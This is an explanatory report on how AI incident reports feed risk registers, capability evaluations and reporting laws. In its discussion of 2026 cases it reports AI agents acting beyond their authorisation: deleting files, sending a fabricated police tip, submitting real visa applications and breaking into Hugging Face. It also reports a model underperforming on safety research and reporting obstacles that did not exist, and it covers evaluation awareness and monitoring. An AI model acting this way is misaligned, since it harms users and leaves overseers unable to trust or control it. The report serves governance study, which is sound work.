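# Incident reports in AI risk registers and dangerous-capability evaluations

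## What incident reports, risk registers and capability evaluations are

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They publish the results, and many have also published policies on what they will do if a model turns out to have such an ability. Customers, outside researchers and the developers' own staff also come across things that models have actually done, such as a coding assistant wiping a folder or a chatbot giving instructions that it should have refused to give.

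An incident report records a single incident. A risk register is an organisation's running list of risks, each with a likelihood, a severity, controls, an owner and a review date. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. In principle, an incident report can lead an organisation to change an entry in its register or run a new evaluation. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether this happens at AI developers, partly because different bodies use the same words for different things.

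### Flaws, hazards, near misses and incidents

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition starts with a condition and ends with an event. A flaw is a weakness in the system, such as a coding agent (a model that can run commands on a user's computer) failing to check where a file link leads. Safety engineers call such a condition a hazard, which *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, defines as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. In this example, an incident becomes possible once the agent works in a folder that contains a misleading link. Wei and Heim count both harm events and near misses as incidents.

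In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could cause such harm but has not is an AI hazard. A near miss is therefore an incident for Wei and Heim but a hazard for the OECD, so counts made under the two definitions are not comparable.

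Neither definition singles out cases where a system does something nobody permitted but causes no damage, which matter a good deal with agents. "Incident" here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or user had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, it is a near miss if an agent asks permission to delete the wrong folder and the user notices and refuses. Many incidents involve misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from its developer's or user's intentions, but some do not. A user who types the wrong folder name can lose files to an agent that followed the instruction exactly.

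The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves the term "incident reporting" for formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets criteria defined by each jurisdiction's law. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, considers voluntary channels better suited to most near misses. This report uses a broader sense because it is useful for tracing what reaches an assessment. Here, an incident report is a record of one incident or near miss, made by a user, an outside party, a member of staff or an automated monitor.

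### Who reports, and what they can see

Users see the damage an AI system causes. For example, a programmer who loses files to a coding agent knows what she asked for, which files are gone and how the loss affected her. But she has evidence from only one session, and she often cannot tell whether the model, the software around it or her own settings caused the loss.

Outside parties, such as academics and security researchers, can repeat an attempt hundreds of times and try it on several companies' models. But most of them use the same interface as any customer and do not know what the developer has already found. *FLARE-AI* describes how even experienced researchers have trouble working out where to send a report.

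A red team is a group of people, inside or outside the developer, who deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave. Internal red teams can test unreleased versions, including ones without safeguards, and may have logs that outsiders never get, but they see much less of what customers do with the finished product. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want both internal and outside teams to do some of this testing without a fixed list of risk categories, so that they can find risks the assessment missed. Their example is long context, the ability to take in very long documents. A model with this ability might help with dangerous biology by using material that a user supplies, even if it learned nothing of the kind in training. An assessment of only the model's trained knowledge would then need revision.

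These vantage points overlap, which has some value. Wei and Heim cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information on another 7% that had also come in from other sources. A reporting system's capture rate is the share of actual incidents that it records. Estimating that rate requires an independent way of finding unreported incidents.

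### The anatomy of a register entry

The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". The US standards agency NIST adopts this definition, and the template in its *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has twelve columns. The table fills in these columns and adds a review date for an invented company whose coding agent runs 100,000 sessions a month.

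| Column | What it holds | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the risk | 27 |
| Priority | How critical the entry is relative to the others | Low |
| Risk description | A short scenario with cause, event and result | While clearing out a project, the agent deletes files outside the project folder and the user loses work |
| Category | A theme that groups similar risks | Unauthorised actions by agents |
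| Likelihood | Estimated probability before any further response | 1 session in 100,000, or one event a month |
| Impact | The consequence if the scenario occurs | $4,000 of lost work per event |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | $4,000 a month |
| Response type | The general way of handling the risk | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $30,000 |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Require the user's approval for any deletion outside the project folder |
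| Owner | The party accountable for the risk | Head of the coding product |
| Status | Where things stand | Open; approval step in development |
| Review date | When the next assessment is due | 1 March |

Risk managers distinguish several versions of the same estimate. Inherent risk is the risk with no intervention, current risk takes account of measures already in place, and residual risk is what remains after the response. If the approval step stopped nine deletions in ten, entry 27 would have a residual exposure of $400 a month. NIST keeps the register short by moving assumptions, dates and the names of the people involved to a linked "risk detail record", which would normally hold the review date.

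*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a risk register for AI developers that includes an owner, a risk level before and after mitigation, and an action plan. It also includes key risk indicators, which are proxies for the amount of risk, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. Key control indicators are proxies for how well safeguards work, such as the number of monthly interactions in which users get around them. Another field maps levels of risk indicator to the levels of control they require.

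Neither template has a column for incidents. Organisations may add fields, but by default an incident report can affect entry 27 only if somebody reads it and changes another field, most plausibly the likelihood. However, Campos and colleagues suggest that developers could track real-world incidents through usage logs after release and treat the count as a risk indicator.

### What developers publish in place of a register

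Frontier developers rarely publish a risk register, so outsiders have to piece one together from other documents. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and their results. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose overall.

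The frameworks have gaps in important columns when read as a substitute for a risk register. According to the 2025 report, many do not connect a capability to its potential real-world impact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power, so the exposure column has no number. Ownership is also often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell from the documents who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

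Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which unexpected incident reports are likely to reveal. The scores should be read with some caution because the criteria follow a framework by Campos and colleagues, who are also at SaferAI. The criteria also measure written commitments, so a company with an excellent private register could still score badly.

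### From an evaluation to a rating

A capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm could happen and which steps an AI model might make easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes developers building threat models with domain experts, usually from historical data and projections of what AI models will be able to do.

Evaluators choose tasks to fit the threat model. The least demanding approach compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, using standard benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill whose absence currently stops attackers, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The most demanding approach simulates much of the scenario. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the real sequence of steps, some with the model and some without,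 and the evaluators compare success rates.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. Evaluators vary the prompts, supply tools, and check whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sets the standard at the effort a real attacker would make, because the aim is to find an upper bound on capability. If elicitation is weak, a model can cross a capability threshold without its developer noticing.

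The developer then compares the score with a threshold set in advance. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that such numerical links are still hard to establish with current methods. A model below the threshold gets a low rating in that domain. If a model is at or near the threshold, the developer may add safeguards or run a more demanding assessment. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, a developer that cannot meet the required level of control must pause development.

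An incident report could contribute to most of these steps. It might reveal a route to harm missing from the threat model, supply a realistic task, or describe a prompting method that draws out more of the model's capabilities than the evaluators did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share safety information with one another, and the Forum lists model evaluations among the permitted uses of that information.

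### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when pushed, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Deleting files takes almost no skill, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about capability from the event in entry 27. The event is evidence about propensity, however, because the agent deleted files that nobody had asked it to touch. If a security researcher reports that, after a week of effort, she got a model to find and exploit an unknown weakness in widely used software, her report is evidence about capability but doesn't show whether the model would ever do this unprompted.

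Capability and propensity also require different evidence. A single authentic report can establish that a model is capable of something, but it shows only that the rate at which the model does it is above zero. Estimating that rate requires knowing the number of sessions in which the same thing could have happened.

Much of the published methodology is about capability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers also assess whether models can deceive people or undermine human control, but its account of capability assessments leaves out methods for determining alignment and for monitoring harm after release. A team following that account could have nowhere to record a report of deleted files. Campos and colleagues take a broader approach and ask developers to model how "capabilities or propensities" could lead to harm.

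### Four degrees of inclusion

Risk management standards treat recording and reporting as running alongside every stage of the process, from planning to mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers those stages one at a time but leaves out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. This reference uses its own four-part scale for how far an incident report gets: recorded, cited, weighed, tested.

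Suppose a user of the hypothetical coding agent asks it to delete temporary files. The agent follows a link out of the project folder and deletes her documents. She writes to customer support.

The report is recorded once support staff log it. Entry 27 stays as it was, and its owner may never hear of the case.

An incident report is cited if the assessment mentions it. For example, the risk's owner might add a line to the detail record, or the next system card might note that users have reported deletions outside the project folder, while the likelihood column stays at 1 in 100,000.

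Weighing a report means using it to decide the rating. The owner searches the support log and finds six confirmed cases over two months, or 200,000 sessions, which is a rate of 3 in 100,000. Exposure rises from $4,000 to $12,000 a month, and the owner moves the priority from low to moderate. The new estimate is probably still too low, since some users who lost files will not have written in. An owner who examined the six cases and gave reasons for keeping the old rating would also have weighed the report.

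The report doesn't count as tested until engineers turn it into a test. They build a project folder with the same kind of link, give the agent the same instruction 1,000 times on an isolated machine, and count the deletions. If there are 40, the rate is 4%. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 3 in 100,000, because the 4% applies only to folders with such a link, which are rare. The test is useful because the company can run it on its next model before any customer has it.

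The degrees usually build on one another, although engineers can write a test from a report that no risk owner has weighed. Outsiders can also see some degrees more easily than others. They normally cannot see a support log, and a sentence in a system card proves only that the developer cited the report. To show that it weighed the report, the developer would have to publish the rating and the reasoning behind it.

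## What laws and developers' policies require

A law can require a developer to report an incident to a public authority (a reporting duty). It can also require the developer to consider that incident when it next rates the risk of its models (an assessment duty). A company can meet either duty without the other. For example, it might notify a regulator within two days but leave every rating unchanged, or revise its whole risk register after an incident without telling anyone. Legislators have defined the reporting duties in detail, with lists of events and deadlines. The assessment duties are much looser and mostly let the developer decide what an incident means for its ratings.

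### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter turns "undue delay" into numbers. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model led to:

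- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The deadline for the initial report is counted from when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Commitment 9 also lists sources from which signatories might learn of incidents, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

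These thresholds exclude most of what users report. The programmer whose coding agent deleted her documents lost perhaps $4,000 of work. That loss is unlikely to count as serious harm to property, so the developer would probably not have to report it to the AI Office.

Her report could still matter under the Code's assessment duties. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent information", meaning information about a risk that doesn't come from testing the model in question. Suggested methods include reviewing historical incident data and incident databases. Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring, or tracking a model after release, and its examples include end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident report forms. Signatories do this monitoring partly to find out whether they need to update the Model Report, the risk assessment they file with the AI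 Office.

Measure 3.1 comes closer than any other binding rule discussed here to requiring developers to weigh incident reports. But the methods it lists are examples, and a signatory that relied on literature reviews and expert interviews could plausibly satisfy it without consulting an incident database. The Code also sets no number of reports, or change in their rate, at which a developer must revise a rating. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, so it is subject to the Act's general duty but not to the Code's more detailed measures.

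### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

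Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

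Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged, and it applies only if the developer judges that catastrophic risk has risen.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require any link between the two processes, so a framework can cover both even if the teams responsible for them never communicate. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

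New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The amended text closely follows California's law, so the reporting threshold is similarly high.

Deadlines like these run from discovery or determination, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company took 72 days to notice. A 15-day limit that runs from discovery would not have shortened that delay, and a false tip that injures nobody probably isn't reportable in California anyway.

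### The federal steps of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model had been asked to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found and used the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

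The White House responded through its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays a report that the force called disclosure and remedy a national security obligation for AI companies. The force did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement.

An interview with the force's head, Jay Clayton, eight days later makes the legal position look less settled. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the force as still considering mandatory reporting, with recommendations due 120 days after 4 October, or about 1 February 2027. On 12 November its members were still discussing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The October demand is therefore better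 read as political pressure than as a reporting duty with a defined trigger.

On 16 October, NIST published a more detailed document together with two other federal agencies, the NSA (which gathers signals intelligence) and CISA (which works on civilian cybersecurity). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a commentary by lawyers in the National Law Review, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. It defines a "control near-miss" as an event that fell short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

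An event counts even if no one outside the developer is harmed, so the visa applications and many smaller cases qualify. However, the agencies exclude actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The *TechRadar* author objects that affected companies need protection from those events too. The exclusion has some merit for risk assessment, because obeying a hidden instruction and breaking limits unprompted are evidence of different weaknesses, but a developer still needs to record both.

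The practices go further than any of the laws on what should happen inside the company. Before starting a training run or evaluation, the organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment, and its leaders should be satisfied with the risk. After an incident, it should write an after-action report and document how much residual risk it accepts. It should also check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. An organisation could do all this without testing the next model, because a replay doesn't show whether a different model would try to get around the controls.

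The practices also include voluntarily sharing incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, once developers have met any legal duty to report. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Use in the developer's own assessment |
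|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Death, serious harm, serious cyber breach, disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days after awareness | Must gather outside information and monitor after release; incident data is a suggested source |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Large developers must describe risk assessment and incident response, with no required link |
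| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Close to California's | 72 hours after determination | Close to California's |
| White House demand | AI companies | Incidents involving their models, with no detailed criteria | Immediately | Must remedy harm |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None for voluntary reports | Assess risk before runs; replay incidents against new controls |

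### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

The laws leave the assessment duty so open that much depends on developers' own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both California's law and the EU Code, and it deals with incidents in three places.

The section on incident response draws on the widest range of sources. OpenAI may learn of a potential safety incident through automated monitoring, escalation by an employee, feedback from end users (including support tickets and external reporting forms), notice from a regulator or the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an incident and how severe it is. Response teams look for the root cause, and OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". Staff also determine whether the law requires a report to an authority. But this section includes no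 step for investigators to share their findings with the people who rate the model's risk.

That link appears in a list of sources in the section on risk analysis. Risk assessments draw on model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation, what OpenAI has learned from its other released models, monitoring after release and, "if applicable", its investigations of serious or critical incidents. "If applicable" could mean that some models won't have had a serious incident or, less charitably, that the assessors decide whether an investigation applies. Either way, only investigations of serious or critical incidents are included, so a support ticket about deleted files would have to reach the assessors as "post-release monitoring". OpenAI doesn't explain how tickets become monitoring data.

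The third place is the section on updating Model Reports, which applies to models covered by the EU Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", it will carry out a new assessment and update the report as appropriate. The section gives a serious incident as one example. Separately, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed.

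This exception fits capability risks better than propensity risks. Suppose 50 users report over six months that an agent ignored their instructions, and no single case is serious. The reports concern how often the model misbehaves, but its capabilities are the same as at release, so a routine review that looks only at capability could miss them. OpenAI could still act under the "materially undermined" clause, but someone would first have to notice the pattern and argue that it matters.

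The company's risk tiers also emphasise capability. Its loss-of-control tiers describe how well a model can complete complex projects, evade detection or act on its own. An incident showing a new skill could move a model up a tier, but a series of clumsy, unauthorised deletions probably couldn't.

OpenAI's framework contains one good reason to take incident reports seriously. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world. If so, we should expect users to occasionally report behavior that evaluators failed to elicit, and such a report ought to prompt a second look at the score.

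### Other developers, and how SaferAI scored them

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, which allows some comparison with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. A framework gets 0% on a criterion the company never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderately detailed one. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

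| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Risk treatment | Tracks changes in outside risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 41% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% | 10% or less |

Two results bear directly on incident reports. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for novel risks after release, and all twelve scored 10% or less on incorporating red-team findings into their risk or threat models. If companies make no written promise to use even their own red teams' findings, their policies give little assurance that they will use an outsider's report.

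Anthropic was the only company to specify intervals for re-evaluating a model in both elapsed time and added computing power, and it scored 100% on that criterion. A fixed schedule at least creates regular occasions when someone could consult the incident log. But the study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Version 3 relies on published risk reports, so the scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's current commitments.

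Google DeepMind did best at tracking outside changes in risk because it refers to "model independent information" in its assessments, a term the EU Code also uses, but its discretionary language is a weakness. Meta promises more on monitoring after release and describes concrete threat scenarios, with causal pathways leading to each catastrophic outcome. xAI sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. If a red team reports that a model will help with the third step, an assessor can use the written pathway to see which part of the risk estimate to change. However, neither Meta nor xAI commits to making such changes, and xAI's score of 5% on risk treatment was the lowest of the twelve companies.

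I wouldn't read much into the order of the companies, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things other than written commitments. The low marks for monitoring and red-team findings are more informative, because nearly every company received them.

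Written commitments are also weak evidence about practice. A company may have good practices that it keeps private, or it may fail to do what it wrote. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) after committing to share evaluation results. Asking the companies hasn't helped much. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers, surveyed them on incident response, OpenAI answered that it "has developed and continues to improve" its programmes. To find out whether reports change ratings, an auditor would need to sample incidents from the log and trace each one to the register.

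### The dispute over near misses and thresholds

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, uses the case to argue that current rules miss important events. California officials said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, which for the most part requires injury, death or catastrophic damage. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

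GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting.
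7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Most of these would strengthen the reporting duty. The seventh is closest to an assessment duty, but a developer could fix the fault behind an incident without asking whether its earlier risk estimate was too low. A rule meant to make developers revisit their estimates would have to require them to state, for each serious incident or cluster of reports, which risk rating they reconsidered and why they changed or kept it.

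Current rules partly cover internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default. California can therefore receive a company's assessment of this risk without being told about internal incidents that might contradict it.

One reasonable argument for keeping mandatory reporting thresholds high is that lower ones could produce too many reports. Suppose the invented coding company runs 100,000 sessions a month, and its monitor blocks an out-of-bounds action in one session in 1,000. If each of these counted as a near miss, the company would file 100 reports a month on one product, and the regulator could easily overlook an important one.

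The argument is much weaker for actual control incidents at AI laboratories. The *TechRadar* author counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and his own tally is above 80. Even the larger number is about 20 a month, which a small office could read. For near misses, a regulator could ask for monthly counts by type and the number of sessions, and request full reports only on the worst.

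Cost is another objection. The federal practices ask developers to preserve model weights, intermediate versions, logs and records of rejected actions. Lawyers writing in the *National Law Review* warn that companies will have to reconcile this with their privacy and data-minimisation obligations. Independent investigations would add to the cost. GovAI partly addresses this by reserving them for sufficiently serious cases, but someone would still have to define that threshold.

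The argument that liability discourages candour is harder to answer. Hoefer writes that a useful report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to write less, or to have its lawyers write the report. The Super Intelligence Force seems to have partly accepted this argument. At its November meeting, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report.

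Developers can also brief officials voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum describes informal exchanges about new capabilities or early findings from internal red teams. These exchanges may well be franker, but voluntary disclosure in 2026 was often slow. CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of agent breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Fear of liability may explain some of the delay. If so, a low reporting threshold with legal protection would encourage more candour than a high threshold without it.

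## What published risk assessments record

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty "in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents count as "weighed" on the four-part scale, because Anthropic changed a rating and gave its reason.

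The incidents were mainly evidence about propensity, so it makes sense that they affected the alignment rating. Anthropic's rating for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether the model can replace rare expert talent, and misbehaviour in a hacking test is weak evidence about that. But the alignment rating's move from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret without numbers. An outsider can't tell how much the incidents contributed to the change, or how many more would raise the rating again.

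### Current system cards

The table applies the scale to five developers, with a column for each group of reporters. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, rather than on those developers' own cards. "Not established" means that the quoted phrase doesn't settle the question, not that the developer ignores such reports.

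| Developer and models | Users | Outside parties | Staff and internal red teams | Decisive phrase and its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna update (October 2026) | Probably tested | Not established | Not established | "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users": section heading under Model Safety |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | "on most alignment evaluations": opening highlights |
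| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Not established | Not established | Weighed | "in light of recent incident disclosures": executive summary |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Not established | Not established | Weighed, by reference to an earlier document | "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report": executive summary |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established | "misalignment, and internal-deployment coverage": index, on its updated framework |
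| Meta | Not established | Probably recorded | Not established | "Bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors": index, company highlights |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | "Evaluations have gaping holes": index, recommendations |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) provides the best sign that a developer uses customers' reports. It has a section on cases that users flagged, and the heading suggests that OpenAI collected these cases and ran the new models on them. The section directly follows the material on hallucinations (confident false statements), so many of the cases may be factual errors rather than unauthorised actions like deleting files. Such a test also doesn't show whether the result influenced any risk rating.

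Meta runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The bounties cover factors in catastrophic risk, so some outside reports on severe risks presumably reach a log. It is unclear whether those reports go any further.

Anthropic assigned the same "low" rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Before releasing its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, the company tested how a model might leave a controlled computing environment, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. The tested behavior resembles what agents had done over the summer, although an evaluator could have thought of the test without an incident to prompt it.

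Public documents can't show that a developer disregards incidents, because the developer might rate a risk using hundreds of support tickets and publish only the rating.

### Tests and experience

One complaint about system cards is that they report tests but not experience. Anthropic introduces the main part of both its September cards as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the highlights of OpenAI's November card. The alignment findings in those highlights also come from tests, including the finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

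This is partly because a developer publishes the card when it releases the model, before customers have had much chance to report anything. But the developer already has reports about earlier models, and its own staff have often used the new one for weeks.

Internal use can reveal behaviour that tests miss. One OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured", according to a July statement quoted by thezvi in *openai shares some alignment problems*. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a general explanation. Some behaviour appears only over time, so a short benchmark may miss how a model handles long-term goals, repeated interactions or conflicting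 instructions.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, reports from ordinary use become more valuable relative to test scores.

OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The company's monitors mostly did not flag this as misalignment. The researchers then built a coding evaluation with matched tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to the OpenAI post quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

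Developers have reasons to keep raw experience out of their cards, most obviously privacy. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where a user's mood worsens and to assess whether ChatGPT caused it. The search covers only users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Those users did not necessarily agree to appear in a public document, even anonymously.

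Another reason is that if a model finds an unknown weakness in widely used software, a detailed account could help attackers before anyone repairs it. Many reports are also unverified. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a flag from its automated monitor means only that somebody should review the agent's actions. Monitors can flag legitimate work, and users can blame an agent for their own mistakes.

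These are good reasons to withhold transcripts, delay some details and separate confirmed cases from unconfirmed ones, but much weaker reasons to leave out counts. The invented coding company could write in its next card that it had received six confirmed and eleven unconfirmed reports of deletions outside the project folder, in 200,000 sessions. Readers could then check the company's estimate of likelihood, and the counts would identify nobody and give an attacker nothing useful.

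### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", in a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It had often waited to collect several cases in one report, or had added them to the system card for a new model. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company promised a more regular procedure when it confirmed its agents' part in an incident on a German wiki. OpenAI published the resulting framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026.

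Any OpenAI employee may flag a case for possible disclosure. Technical staff then assess what happened, what remains uncertain, whether to publish and which facts they can share. They also check whether a third party needs private notice first, according to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a case needs further investigation. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

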